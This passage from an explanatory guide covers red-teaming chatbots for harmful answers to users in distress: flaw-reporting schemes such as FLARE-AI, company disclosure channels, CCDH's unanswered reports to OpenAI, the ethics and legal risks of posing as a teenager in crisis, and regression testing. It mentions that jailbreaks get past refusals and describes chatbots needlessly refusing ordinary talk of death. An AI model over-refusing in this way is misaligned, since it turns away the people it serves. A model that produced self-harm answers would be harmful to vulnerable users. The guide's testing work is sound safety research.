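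It is also hard to say when a chatbot is broken and when the company has fixed it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, while a reliable way of getting past the filter is worth reporting. Some mistakes are serious even if they happen once, while others matter only if they happen often. Most chatbot repairs are probably what Spring and colleagues call mitigations, which make a flaw less harmful but leave it in place, rather than fixes, which remove the faulty code or retire the system.

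If Ben finds that one chatbot mishandles a certain kind of distress, other companies' chatbots may well do the same, but he would have to find and complete a separate form for each one. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

Finally, the people at risk are already using the product and can do little to protect themselves. A teenager talking to a chatbot has no patch to install, whereas the owner of a web server can install Carla's patch or switch the server off.

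### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, 2024

The CVE programme covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit, which leaves out most biased or harmful answers. Cattell and his co-authors proposed the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would state that intent and scope in an extended *model card*, a public document that describes what a model is for and where it is known to fail.

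A tester would submit sample prompts, the answers the model should not have given, and an argument that those answers contradict the model card. The developer would check that the samples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour was a flaw. It could reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the tester had chosen a few unrepresentative answers. The tester could then appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential company data without publishing it.

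The panel is the most valuable part of the proposal. Without one, a tester whose report the company rejects can only go to the press, and readers can't tell whether the company was stubborn or the tester careless. Another good idea is for the developer to keep the samples from every accepted report and run them again periodically.

The proposal's weak point is that the developer writes the card. Cattell and colleagues would, for example, let a developer state that a model has no protections and that certain attacks on it are therefore out of scope. A company could similarly exclude emotional support by stating that its chatbot isn't meant for it, however many people use it that way. A "common use" clause would bring such a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, but the proposal doesn't set the threshold, and in the early years each company would decide for itself which uses were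 common.

The scheme was tested at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants worked from detailed model cards and filed statistical reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that the procedure can work when a vendor agrees to take part, but it couldn't show whether a company would accept an unwelcome ruling about its main product.

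### A standard report and a place to send it, 2025

Even if a company followed that procedure perfectly, its competitors would still know nothing about the flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposed a way to share reports. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal's three parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

Testers would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. For harmful answers, they would also state how often relevant prompts produce them. Reporting a rate handles the confirmation problem much better than requiring consistent reproduction, because a company can check a claimed rate of 5% by running the prompts enough times.

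Developers would set up a disclosure programme with a published policy, a broad scope and legal protection for good-faith testers. Testers could report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced and repaired the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which provides none of this. People from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting services of the kind the summary recommends, helped write the paper, but the advice still seems sound.

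The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected developer and to companies that host the model or build apps on it. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and handle requests for more time. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said the existing alternatives are a discreet email that disappears or a public shaming on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

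### FLARE-AI, 2026

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and a partly different team published in June 2026, turns much of the 2025 proposal into working software. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Those who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. The resulting form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it shows reporters only the questions relevant to their case.

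Reporters begin with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Reporters must provide the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, the time and an identifier for themselves. They can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical measures, the people affected, the location, the policy violated, evidence files and plans for publication. They rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because a habit such as flattering the user may seem minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions.

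The reporter can download the finished report without FLARE-AI storing a copy, or send it to the developers, government agencies and databases they choose, all at once. FLARE-AI therefore distributes reports as the 2025 paper wanted a coordination centre to do, but it doesn't set publication dates, which was the centre's other job, and it has no panel like the one Cattell proposed. There is no evidence yet that it gets flaws fixed faster. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped the team improve the form but did not measure what companies did with the reports.

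If a reporter answers "yes" to the question about child sexual abuse material, the submission stops, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The reporter instead gets directions to the proper authorities. Child safety experts suggested also allowing a report that names only the model and the risk.

Self-harm material is usually legal to possess, so it doesn't trigger that stop, but an exact prompt can still hurt someone if it reaches a public database. FLARE-AI is designed to give databases only the public information and developers the full technical details. A careful tester would also keep dangerous wording out of the main description, so that one wrong setting couldn't expose it.

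### A sample report

Suppose Ben finds a self-harm failure in Pebble, a chatbot from Northlight (both invented). His report could look like this, with most of the rows following FLARE-AI's fields.

| Field | Ben's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Ben, journalist, with contact details |
| System | Pebble 4, with the full version number from the settings page |
| Access and location | Phone app, free adult accounts, memory off, United Kingdom |
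| Dates | 2 to 4 November 2026 |
| Harm so far | None known |
| Use by someone with bad intent | Unlikely; the danger is to the user |
| Child sexual abuse material | No |
| What happened | A test persona mentioned thoughts of self-harm and later asked a practical question. Pebble treated the question as routine, gave information that could increase the danger and offered no source of help |
| What should have happened | Pebble should have withheld the information, asked whether the user was safe and given a suitable crisis contact |
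| Frequency | 9 harmful answers in 60 new conversations, spread over 12 accounts (15%) |
| Rule for judging | Two clinicians, working separately, both had to judge that the answer could increase the danger |
| Severity | High for an individual; unknown for society, because only Northlight knows how often users raise the subject |
| Policy violated | Northlight's rule against giving information that assists self-harm |
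| Steps to reproduce | Prompts and transcripts in a separate file, for Northlight's safety team only |
| Other systems | No harmful answers from two rival chatbots in 60 conversations each |
| Publication | On 18 November Ben will publish the description and the rate, without the prompts |

Northlight needs the frequency row most. If the true rate is 15%, its engineers have about a 20% chance of seeing no failure in ten tries, but only a 4% chance in twenty. Ben's estimate is rough, since 60 independent conversations give a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. Northlight could still use it to decide how many times to try, which it could not do with a screenshot.

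### Who accepts reports of harmful answers

Under their latest policies available in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept reports of harmful answers. They mostly keep these reports separate from the programmes that pay for reports of security flaws.

OpenAI has a "Report Content" form for ordinary users. In March 2026 it also launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of some flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. The scheme mostly covers AI agents, company secrets and account integrity, and it excludes *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws if they "facilitate direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A dangerous answer to a suicidal user easily meets the first condition, but it could fail the second because often no discrete step would correct the model's behaviour.

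Anthropic lists an email address where users can report safety issues and jailbreaks, and it runs bounties for weaknesses in its *classifiers*, the filters that screen conversations. In a May 2026 copy of its HackerOne policy, Anthropic excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" from the security programme but welcomes safety reports by email "with enough detail for us to replicate the issue". The policy gives a different address from the one Anthropic lists elsewhere, so a cautious tester might write to both.

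Google sends testers to the feedback buttons inside its products. It told researchers that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* explains that the buttons capture details its safety teams need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context. This helps because testers often leave those details out. But coordinated disclosure is a two-way process, and the buttons don't put Ben in touch with anyone who can agree on a publication date.

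The evidence for Meta and Microsoft is older and less clear. Piao and colleagues, whose data run to August 2025, classed both as active supporters of AI flaw reports, along with Google and Anthropic, meaning that the companies encouraged such reports and gave researchers guidance. This doesn't establish that Meta or Microsoft would accept a report about a bad answer to someone in distress.

Smaller companies are often harder to reach. Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in 10 policies and excluded in 12, while jailbreaks were in scope in 3 and excluded in 8. The companies' most common reasons for excluding a problem were that it had no demonstrable impact or was expected model behavior.

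These exclusions are more defensible than they look. A bounty pays per flaw, and a company that paid for every bad answer would soon have thousands of claims for slight rewordings of one prompt. Companies are more open to criticism for what they offer in place of a bounty. Content problems such as toxicity, discrimination and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors treated such problems as in scope. Piao and colleagues recommend that the rest at least run a dedicated channel for safety reports and track the trends, though they don't argue that these vendors should start paying for such reports.

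### Twenty reports to OpenAI

Reports submitted through a company's form may go unanswered. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested the form that OpenAI offers to users in the European Union. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes how researchers created an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with GPT-5 on 16 September, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses separately, choosing the matching category on the form for each.

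They then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. One reply came, on 24 September. It did not identify the report it was answering, offer next steps, or give any assurance that OpenAI would deal with the problem.

This is poor service. A child who reported a frightening answer would not have known whether anyone had read her message, and a researcher trying to coordinate disclosure would have had no confirmation, no contact and no date for a fix. Of the four developer forms in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, this form was the only one with neither a process for sharing reports with other organisations nor a route to publication.

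But the test doesn't support CCDH's broader claim that OpenAI "fails to act". The researchers measured whether OpenAI replied to the reports, and a company can fix a flaw without replying. They could have checked by giving GPT-5 the same prompts again after the two weeks. An unchanged rate of harmful answers would have made the claim much stronger, though an improvement would not have proved that the reports caused it.

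The 20 reports also give a poor estimate of how often OpenAI replies. Even if they were independent, one reply in 20 would be compatible with a true reply rate from about 0.1% to 25%. But they all came from one account, on one day, about two conversations, so OpenAI's staff or software may have treated them as a single complaint and answered it once. That would explain why the reply named no particular report, although it should then have said that it covered them all. Twenty accounts reporting one response each, on different days, would have given a much better estimate of the form's reply rate. Neither design could show how OpenAI handles reports sent through its other channels.

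OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the test. In a statement about British law, OpenAI says it aims to review and remove illegal content "as swiftly as possible" once it learns of it, including through users' reports. That policy suits a social network better than a chatbot. Removing an illegal post protects everyone who would have seen it, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who has already read it. Protecting the next user requires a change to the model or its filters. Much of what CCDH reported may not have been illegal anyway.

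The results reached the press on 30 October. Brandstätter (2025), in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*, noted that the European Commission was then considering whether to subject ChatGPT to the stricter duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines.

### Publish now or wait?

The best argument for waiting to publish is that readers can use a report to get the dangerous answer before the developer fixes the flaw. Longpre and Appel warn that the risk is greater when other companies' models share the flaw, because one company's fix leaves the rest exposed. Waiting also lets the developer correct the tester, as OpenAI did when Common Sense Media showed it a draft.

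The best argument for publishing at once is that secrecy protects chatbot users much less than it protects the owners of web servers. An attacker generally has to know about a server's security hole to exploit it, but a person in distress can get a harmful answer from a chatbot without knowing about the flaw. Until the flaw is fixed, secrecy also prevents parents, teachers and doctors from warning anyone.

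A little arithmetic helps to decide between them. Let h be the number of harmful answers that ordinary users receive each day, and e the number of extra ones each day that publicity would cause. Suppose the company would take W days to repair the flaw after a private report and P days after a public one. Publishing at once leads to fewer harmful answers if

(h + e) × P < h × W, which is the same as W / P > 1 + e / h

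If h is 50 and a story with the exact prompts would add 100 a day, publicity is worthwhile only if it makes the repair more than three times as fast. If the story leaves out the prompts and adds only 5 a day, a repair just over 10% faster is enough. Withholding the prompts can therefore matter more than the date of publication.

The formula treats all harmful answers as equally bad, which they aren't. Many of the extra users would be curious readers in no danger, but some would be vulnerable people looking for exactly that answer. The formula also leaves out anyone the story warns away.

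How much faster publicity works is uncertain. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study of ordinary software, which found that disclosure greatly accelerated the release of patches. The chatbot cases suggest the same. NEDA withdrew Tessa, and Google removed two liver-test summaries, after the failures became public. Meta made some changes after the Wall Street Journal privately shared its results, but it knew the newspaper was going to print the story. An ordinary user who fills in a form poses no such threat and may get little response, as CCDH's 20 reports show.

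When ordinary prompts can produce a harmful answer, the sensible course is to tell the company, give it a week or two to check, and then publish the finding without the prompts. Ben's sample report does this, with two weeks between his last test and his story. If the danger is severe and the company doesn't reply, a few days is long enough. Few people would accidentally discover a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but many could learn it from a published report. A wait of something like the 90 days usual in software is therefore easier to justify, provided that the tester has told every affected developer.

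In either case, the tester should state the publication date in the first message and keep to it. A tester who promises to wait for a fix could wait forever, since a harmful answer may become rarer without disappearing. Ben can instead repeat his 60 conversations the day before publication and publish both rates of harmful answers, so that readers can see how the rate changed after he told Northlight.

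## Posing as a person in crisis: ethics and legal risk

Ben's report to Northlight described a user who mentioned self-harm. Ben had invented the user and typed the messages himself, without asking Northlight's permission. Such tests can harm real people, and they usually break the chatbot company's rules.

### Deceiving a company

A company can reasonably object to Ben's lie. He accepted its terms when he opened the account, then pretended to be someone else. Fake users also spoil a company's safety data. Meta's count of sexual responses to under-18s, for example, may have included responses to the Wall Street Journal's testers.

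If testers announced themselves, the company could give their accounts stricter filters, and parents would learn little about the version their children use. Restaurant critics book under false names for the same reason. A tester's false persona also does the company little harm as long as it talks only to software. Meta evidently accepts the method, since its contractors posed as minors on rival chatbots.

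Ben has the better case if he limits the deception. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes a good way to do this. The group asks the product's maker for information before testing and shows the maker its findings before publication, as it did with ChatGPT for Teens. This way, the company can know about a test without knowing which teenager is made up.

### What the work does to testers

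Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), told the Associated Press in a story carried by PBS that he started crying when he read the farewell notes ChatGPT had written for his group's 13-year-old persona, even though he knew the girl did not exist. His researchers also read all 1,200 responses from the developer interface. At a minute each, that would take one person 20 hours, or 40 hours in total if two people judged every response.

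Adult testers choose this work and can stop, and teenagers may already be reading the same answers alone. But playing a person in crisis is probably harder than reading about one, because the tester has to write convincingly as someone in despair and then read a reply composed for that person. The testers with the most insight may also be the most vulnerable. Sharon Maxwell, who exposed the chatbot Tessa's dieting advice, had lived with an eating disorder since childhood.

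The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, warns that covering suicide may affect media professionals themselves. Common Sense Media's published account of its method describes personas, repeated prompts and expert advisers, but it does not mention support for the people who play the personas. The group may well provide some.

At a minimum, a team should keep sessions short, give testers a clinician to talk to, and let anyone leave the work without explaining why. Software such as DistressBench's AI judges can take over much of the reading, and people can check a sample.

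### False alarms

A staged crisis can take up the time of people who deal with real ones. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, for example, OpenAI's reviewers probably spent time on fictional teenagers before they sent the alerts.

The extra work for reviewers depends on the size of the company. In a hypothetical case where reviewers handle 2,000 conversations a day, a dozen staged ones add 0.6% to their work. At a hypothetical start-up whose reviewers handle 40 a day, they add 30%, and a real teenager might wait longer as a result. But parents rely on these alerts, and outsiders have no other practical way to find out whether they arrive. That justifies a small test of the alerts, though testing what the chatbot writes doesn't require a linked parent.

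A worse false alarm would send the police or an ambulance to someone's home. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how ChatGPT directs users to emergency help in the most serious cases, leaving them to call for it themselves. But any company that believed a child was about to die might call for help itself.

Testers can prevent most of this. They should link a persona only to a "parent" account the team controls, and never use a real person's name, address or school. A colleague should watch that account's email and phone during the test, and tell anyone who makes contact that the crisis is staged. Telling them ends the conversation, but the team has already learned that the alert works.

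Posing as someone who threatens other people requires more caution. OpenAI takes action, including revoking access, when it detects someone who may be planning violence, so such a test could get the tester banned.

### Test chats as training data

A company could use some of a tester's conversations to train its next model. A few dozen invented crises would hardly change how a chatbot responds to distress in general. But if the company picks out the failed conversations and trains the model to handle them better, the model may improve mainly on those prompts. A re-test with the same wording would then make the product look safer than it is.

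Ben can guard against this by writing 60 prompts and choosing 30 at random for his first test. He doesn't enter the other 30 into any chatbot until the company announces a fix, and then he runs all 60. Suppose the first 30 drew harmful answers 15% of the time before the fix and 2% after it, while the unused 30 draw them 12% of the time. If he has run each prompt often enough to rule out chance, the company has mostly fixed the wording it had already seen. Ben should also opt out of having his chats used for training wherever the settings allow.

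Testers face restrictions on training too. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits people from supplying its models' outputs to train models meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban also covers labels, scores and outputs from an evaluation. If Ben sent graded ChatGPT transcripts to a rival to help it train away the same failure, he might break this rule, even though telling every affected developer is otherwise good practice. He could instead send the rival the prompts he wrote and let it collect and grade its own chatbot's answers.

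### Invented people and what they leave out

Nobody could ethically run these tests on people at risk. A test is only useful if the chatbot might answer badly, and a bad answer could contribute to someone's death. A responsible researcher who was watching would step in, which would end the test.

Testers therefore use three kinds of substitute, each with its own weakness.

| Substitute | Advantage | What it loses |
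|---|---|---|
| A persona that a tester plays | The tester can react to the chatbot and follow up its suggestions | Adults have to guess how a distressed 13-year-old writes |
| A script by clinicians, as in DistressBench | The signs of danger are clinically plausible, and every model gets the same messages | A fixed script can't answer if the chatbot asks whether the user is safe |
| A user that software plays, as in Transluce's study | Researchers can run tens of thousands of conversations that respond to the chatbot | The software may describe its distress more clearly than a frightened person would |

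Testers can make these substitutes more lifelike by using real material. Common Sense Media draws on examples of real conversations between children, and Transluce drew on patterns from real chats. Even so, an invented user seldom has months of history with the chatbot. The tests also measure harmful answers but not the amount of harm they cause, because no substitute can show what a real person would have done after reading the answer.

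Adults who have recovered from a crisis could donate their old chat histories, which would provide realistic conversations without exposing anyone to new danger. But the collection would exclude people who died or are still very ill, so it might not include the worst conversations.

### What the WHO asks of journalists

The WHO's guide, now in its fourth version, summarises research on how news coverage affects suicide. Widely publicised stories of deaths by suicide are often followed by more suicides. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel whose publication preceded a number of suicides. The risk is greater when coverage is prominent, sensational or explicit about the method, and when the person who died was a celebrity or resembled the reader in age, gender or ethnicity.

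The opposite is the Papageno effect, in which stories about someone who gets through a crisis and seeks help may prevent deaths. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide until others remind him of alternatives. The guide calls the evidence that media coverage can help or hinder prevention "overwhelming", but describes the evidence on stories of recovery only as "increasing".

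A chatbot test with an invented user involves no death, so this research applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is close when a story describes a method, because a reader can use the information whether or not anyone has died. It is probably also fairly close when a 13-year-old reads about a 13-year-old persona.

Most of the guide's advice translates easily.

| WHO advice | In a story about a chatbot test |
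|---|---|
| Don't describe the method | Leave out methods, substances and quantities in the answer |
| Don't name or describe the location | Leave out places, such as the structures ChatGPT listed for Futurism |
| Don't report the details of a suicide note | Report that the chatbot wrote one, without quoting it |
| Don't use photographs, recordings or digital links | Leave out screenshots of the harmful text and links to the chat |
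| Don't use sensational headlines or repeat stories unduly | Put the product and the finding in the headline, and report a re-test only if it adds something |
| Do explain where to get help | Give a crisis contact that works in the readers' country |

The advice on images and links is awkward for testers, because recordings and shared links are often their best evidence.

### Publishing enough for someone else to check

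The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of CCDH's conversations with ChatGPT but did not print the notes, the poems about self-harm or the details of the harmful information. It also gave readers a crisis number. The reporting was careful, but it quoted Ahmed giving the calorie figure from a dangerous diet and repeated the excuses that had got past ChatGPT's refusals. These lapses are easy to overlook because neither looks like a description of a method.

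Transluce's published transcripts are easier to check, but any dangerous passages in them are also easier to find. FLARE-AI compromises by reserving technical details for developers.

Publishing a summary of a prompt instead of its exact wording protects readers but makes replication harder. Suppose the original prompt draws a harmful answer 30% of the time, and a second tester who has only the summary writes a milder version that draws one 10% of the time. Ten tries would produce no harmful answer about 3% of the time with the original but 35% of the time with the milder version, so readers might doubt a true finding.

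A workable rule is to withhold only what could endanger a reader:

- details of a method, or of a dangerous diet
- farewell notes and other writing that makes self-harm attractive
- wording that got past a safeguard

The tester publishes everything else, including the persona, the subject, the model and date, the number of tries, the count of harmful answers and the rule for judging them. If a persona says she feels hopeless and the chatbot offers no source of help, the failure is an omission, so the tester can usually quote the whole exchange safely. Many of the failures testers found in 2026 were omissions, including the missing hotlines in ChatGPT for Teens.

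The developer should get the complete file, and so should qualified researchers who agree not to publish the dangerous parts. A university or another independent body should decide who qualifies, because the developer would have a reason to turn away its critics and the tester might prefer to turn away sceptics.

Ben can also show that nobody has altered the file since publication. He adds random text to it, runs it through a standard program, SHA-256, and prints the resulting 64-character string in his story. Anyone who later receives the file can run the same program, and if even one letter has changed, the string will almost certainly be different. The string doesn't reveal the prompts, and the random text stops people from confirming a guess at them. The string can't prove that the conversations were genuine, so other testers still need to repeat them.

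### What the terms of service prohibit

In October 2025, Robbie Torney told the US Senate on behalf of Common Sense Media that the organization's assessments "technically violate the Terms of Service of virtually every major platform we evaluate", and gave four examples (Torney, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*).

| Company | Clause Torney cited in October 2025 | Does it cover an adult who poses as a distressed teenager? |
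|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards" | Yes, the first clause covers it almost exactly |
| Meta | No overriding of safety or privacy filters | Probably, if the tester tries to get past a refusal; less clearly if the tester asks a plain question |
| Character.AI | No misrepresenting an affiliation or evading technological measures | Doubtful, because an age is not obviously an affiliation |
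| Google | No "misleading activities" | Possibly; Torney wrote only that the clause could be read this way |

"Technically violate" is therefore a fair description for OpenAI and a more debatable one for Google and Character.AI.

OpenAI has revised its policy twice since Torney answered, and both clauses are still there. The current version also prohibits "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", so a tester who poses as a child and asks for such a scene breaks the rules even if ChatGPT refuses. Another passage permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but it is in the section on training other models and applies "within these boundaries". A tester could argue that this passage allows safety research. OpenAI could answer that the specific ban on unsolicited safety testing still applies, and OpenAI's reading is probably the better one.

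OpenAI has a legitimate reason for such a ban. Someone looking for dangerous information can claim to be a researcher, and the company can't easily tell during a conversation whether the claim is true. But the ban's wording also covers the Youth AI Safety Institute, even though OpenAI responded to the institute's results by welcoming independent evaluation.

A company's written terms don't reliably predict how it will treat testers. Torney listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the most cooperative companies in Common Sense Media's assessments, and Meta and Character.AI among the least. He acknowledged that companies may choose not to enforce their terms against a child-safety nonprofit, but he worried that a company could threaten to sue or close the accounts halfway through an assessment. Closing the accounts could ruin a before-and-after comparison, and these risks might deter a smaller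 group from starting one.

### Safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action and account bans. Longpre and Appel want developers to publish rules of engagement for researchers and commit not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke those rules. They and their co-authors drafted legal language that companies could adopt.

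A company's safe-harbour promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and the company writes the rules. If those rules required its approval before publication, the company could choose which testers to protect. Torney asked Congress for a federal law that would protect testers from liability for breaching terms and under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He also wanted it to stop companies from retaliating with account suspensions, subpoenas or threats to sue. A law would be much harder for a company to undo than a promise, but Congress would have to define good faith precisely enough to exclude people who only claim to be testing.

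OpenAI's usage policies contain no general safe harbour. The company may grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This could work well for a laboratory with a long-term project, but it suits a journalist badly because OpenAI would learn of the test in advance and could refuse it.

OpenAI's safety bounty does not fill the gap either. It invites tests for the flaws it covers but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI also runs private campaigns for particular kinds of harm, and its announcement gives biological risks as the example. A similar campaign on self-harm would give testers some of the protection they lack if it were open to outside researchers and gave them the right to publish.

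### Sexual material involving children

A safe harbour from a company can't make illegal material legal. Asking an image generator for sexual pictures of a child is no less an offence when done for research, unless the law provides an exemption. The tester can't know in advance that the system will refuse, and if it produces an image, the tester may possess illegal material.

Even the developer may avoid such tests, as X and xAI did with Grok. OpenAI prohibits child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI made any part of it, and reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for these reports.

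Text needs care as well, because OpenAI also reports "other child sexual abuse conduct", and its software could flag an adult who writes sexual messages while posing as a 13-year-old as an offender. Testers can learn a good deal without writing such messages. They can test whether the chatbot keeps to its rules by having the persona ask it to be her boyfriend, and stop as soon as it agrees. Anyone who thinks a more explicit test is necessary should get a lawyer's advice first and leave images to bodies with legal authority to handle them.

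### X's lawsuit against CCDH

In July 2023, X sued CCDH, one of the groups that test chatbots, though over its work on the social network. CCDH had used automated software to collect posts from X for research that criticised the company. X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

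X could cite the platform's terms of service. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, CCDH accepted them when it opened an account in 2019, and they prohibited scraping (the automated copying of data) without consent but did not define the word.

Judge Charles Breyer nevertheless dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups had supported CCDH, arguing that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism and recover damages for harm to their reputation. The institute describes this argument in *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

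X appealed the dismissal of its lawsuit (Reuters, *Musk’s X Corp appeals dismissal of lawsuit against anti-hate group*). In November 2024 the same groups filed a brief, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024), asking the appeals court to uphold the dismissal. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026.

The dismissal is encouraging for a tester whose report embarrasses a chatbot company, since the company might well bring a similar claim. But it is one trial judge's decision, and X has challenged it. It also doesn't give anyone a right to keep an account after breaking the terms.

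Defending a lawsuit can also be ruinously expensive. In a separate dispute with X, Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, says it has spent millions of dollars fighting the company. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court let X continue its cases in Ireland and Singapore because the group had waited too long to try to stop them. Few newsrooms or charities could afford to defend themselves in three countries over one report.

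### The US government's action against Imran Ahmed

On 23 December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on Imran Ahmed, CCDH's British chief executive, and four other Europeans, according to Reuters' *US Judge halts detention of anti-disinformation campaigner Imran Ahmed* (2025). The government accused them of working to censor speech or burden American technology companies with regulation.

Ahmed lives in Washington as a permanent resident and doesn't need a visa to stay, so the greater threat to him was a provision that allows deportation on foreign policy grounds. He sued the next day, and on 25 December Judge Broderick temporarily blocked the government from detaining him. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports his claim that officials were punishing him for his research and advocacy.

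The bans were part of a wider policy against foreign nationals whom the government considered complicit in censoring Americans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* explains that in December 2025 the government extended the policy from visa applicants to permanent residents. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents academics, journalists and campaign groups, challenged the policy in *CITR v Rubio* (2026). In July 2026 Chief Judge Boasberg blocked the government from enforcing the policy while the case continued.

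Ahmed's own case went worse: Judge Loretta Preska dismissed it on 8 September because a recent appeals ruling left her without jurisdiction, Singh and Raymond reported in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (2026). She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", and kept the order against his detention in force for five business days so that he could appeal. CCDH says in *We will not be silenced* (2026) that it asked her to extend that protection. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

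The government argues that people like Ahmed press platforms to suppress lawful American speech, and CCDH does campaign for stricter rules as well as publish research. That argument hardly applies to testing whether a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, because such a test removes nobody's posts. There is also little sign that chatbot tests prompted the government's action. In its September statement, CCDH cited its count of Grok's sexualised images, but it published that count in January 2026, after the visa bans. Preska's order describes the government as making Ahmed deportable for his "lobbying and advocacy efforts".

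A tester who is a US citizen and only publishes results faces much less risk of this kind. Foreign researchers in the United States who also campaign for regulation have good reason to consult an immigration lawyer before putting their names on a report.

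## How developers and regulators should use re-test results

Ben has sent Northlight his 60 conversations with Pebble, nine of which drew a harmful answer. Northlight would do more good by turning his report into a test that it runs on every new version than by blocking his wording and announcing a fix, because a failure that was repaired in one model can return in a later one. A regulator who reads Ben's story would have to decide whether nine bad answers justify a letter, an investigation or a fine.

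### Turning one report into a recurring test

Software engineers rerun *regression tests* whenever a program changes to check whether old bugs have returned. Northlight could build one from Ben's report in six steps.

1. Reproduce the failure. Engineers run Ben's conversations on the same version, app and kind of account. At Ben's estimated rate of 15%, 30 conversations should be enough.
2. Estimate the rate. They run 400 conversations and get 52 harmful answers, or 13%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 17%. They also search the company's logs for similar conversations, to find out how many real users received such an answer.
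3. Write varied versions, with other wordings, ages and languages, and with the signs of distress further from the practical question. Half of these go into a reserve set that the people making the repair never see.
4. Make the repair, then run both sets again on the product that people use.
5. Run both sets before every release, and whenever someone changes the hidden instructions or filters.
6. Publish the rates before and after the repair, with the dates, versions, number of conversations and rule for judging. The prompts stay private if they could endanger anyone.

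The reserve set does the same job as the prompts Ben kept back from his first test.

The fifth step needs a rule for deciding when a bad result is more than noise. Suppose the repair brings the rate down to 2%. In 400 independent conversations, a new version that is no worse would still give 14 or more harmful answers about 3% of the time. A version whose rate had risen back to 5% would reach 14 about 94% of the time, so 14 is a reasonable limit for holding back a release. But a company with 50 such tests would get at least one false alarm in about four out of five releases, so the team should repeat a failed test with fresh conversations before concluding that the new model is worse.

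### Why a narrow fix looks better than it is

Suppose that Ben had printed his exact prompt, that Pebble failed on 15% of tries with any wording, and that Northlight then blocked only the printed one. The rate anyone now sees depends on the share s of their tries that use the printed wording:

observed rate = s × 0% + (1 − s) × 15%

Most people who check Northlight's fix will copy the prompt from the story. If the fix eliminates harmful replies to that prompt but not to other wording, and 80% of their tries use it, they will see the rate of harmful replies fall from 15% to 3% and conclude that Northlight has nearly solved the problem. People in distress haven't read the story and use their own words. If 2% of them happen to type the printed prompt, their rate will fall only from 15% to 14.7%.

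The company can mislead itself in the same way if its regression test contains only the prompts outsiders sent in. The January 2026 liver searches may be an example, since Google's summaries disappeared for the queries the Guardian had named but at first remained for two close rewordings.

### Measuring over-correction

A chatbot that refuses to discuss death at all would pass Ben's test perfectly, but it would also turn away a widow, a nursing student and a novelist. Northlight should therefore also test ordinary conversations that resemble the dangerous ones, and publish the failure rate for each set. This example is invented.

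| Version | Harmful answers in risky conversations | Needless refusals or referrals in ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
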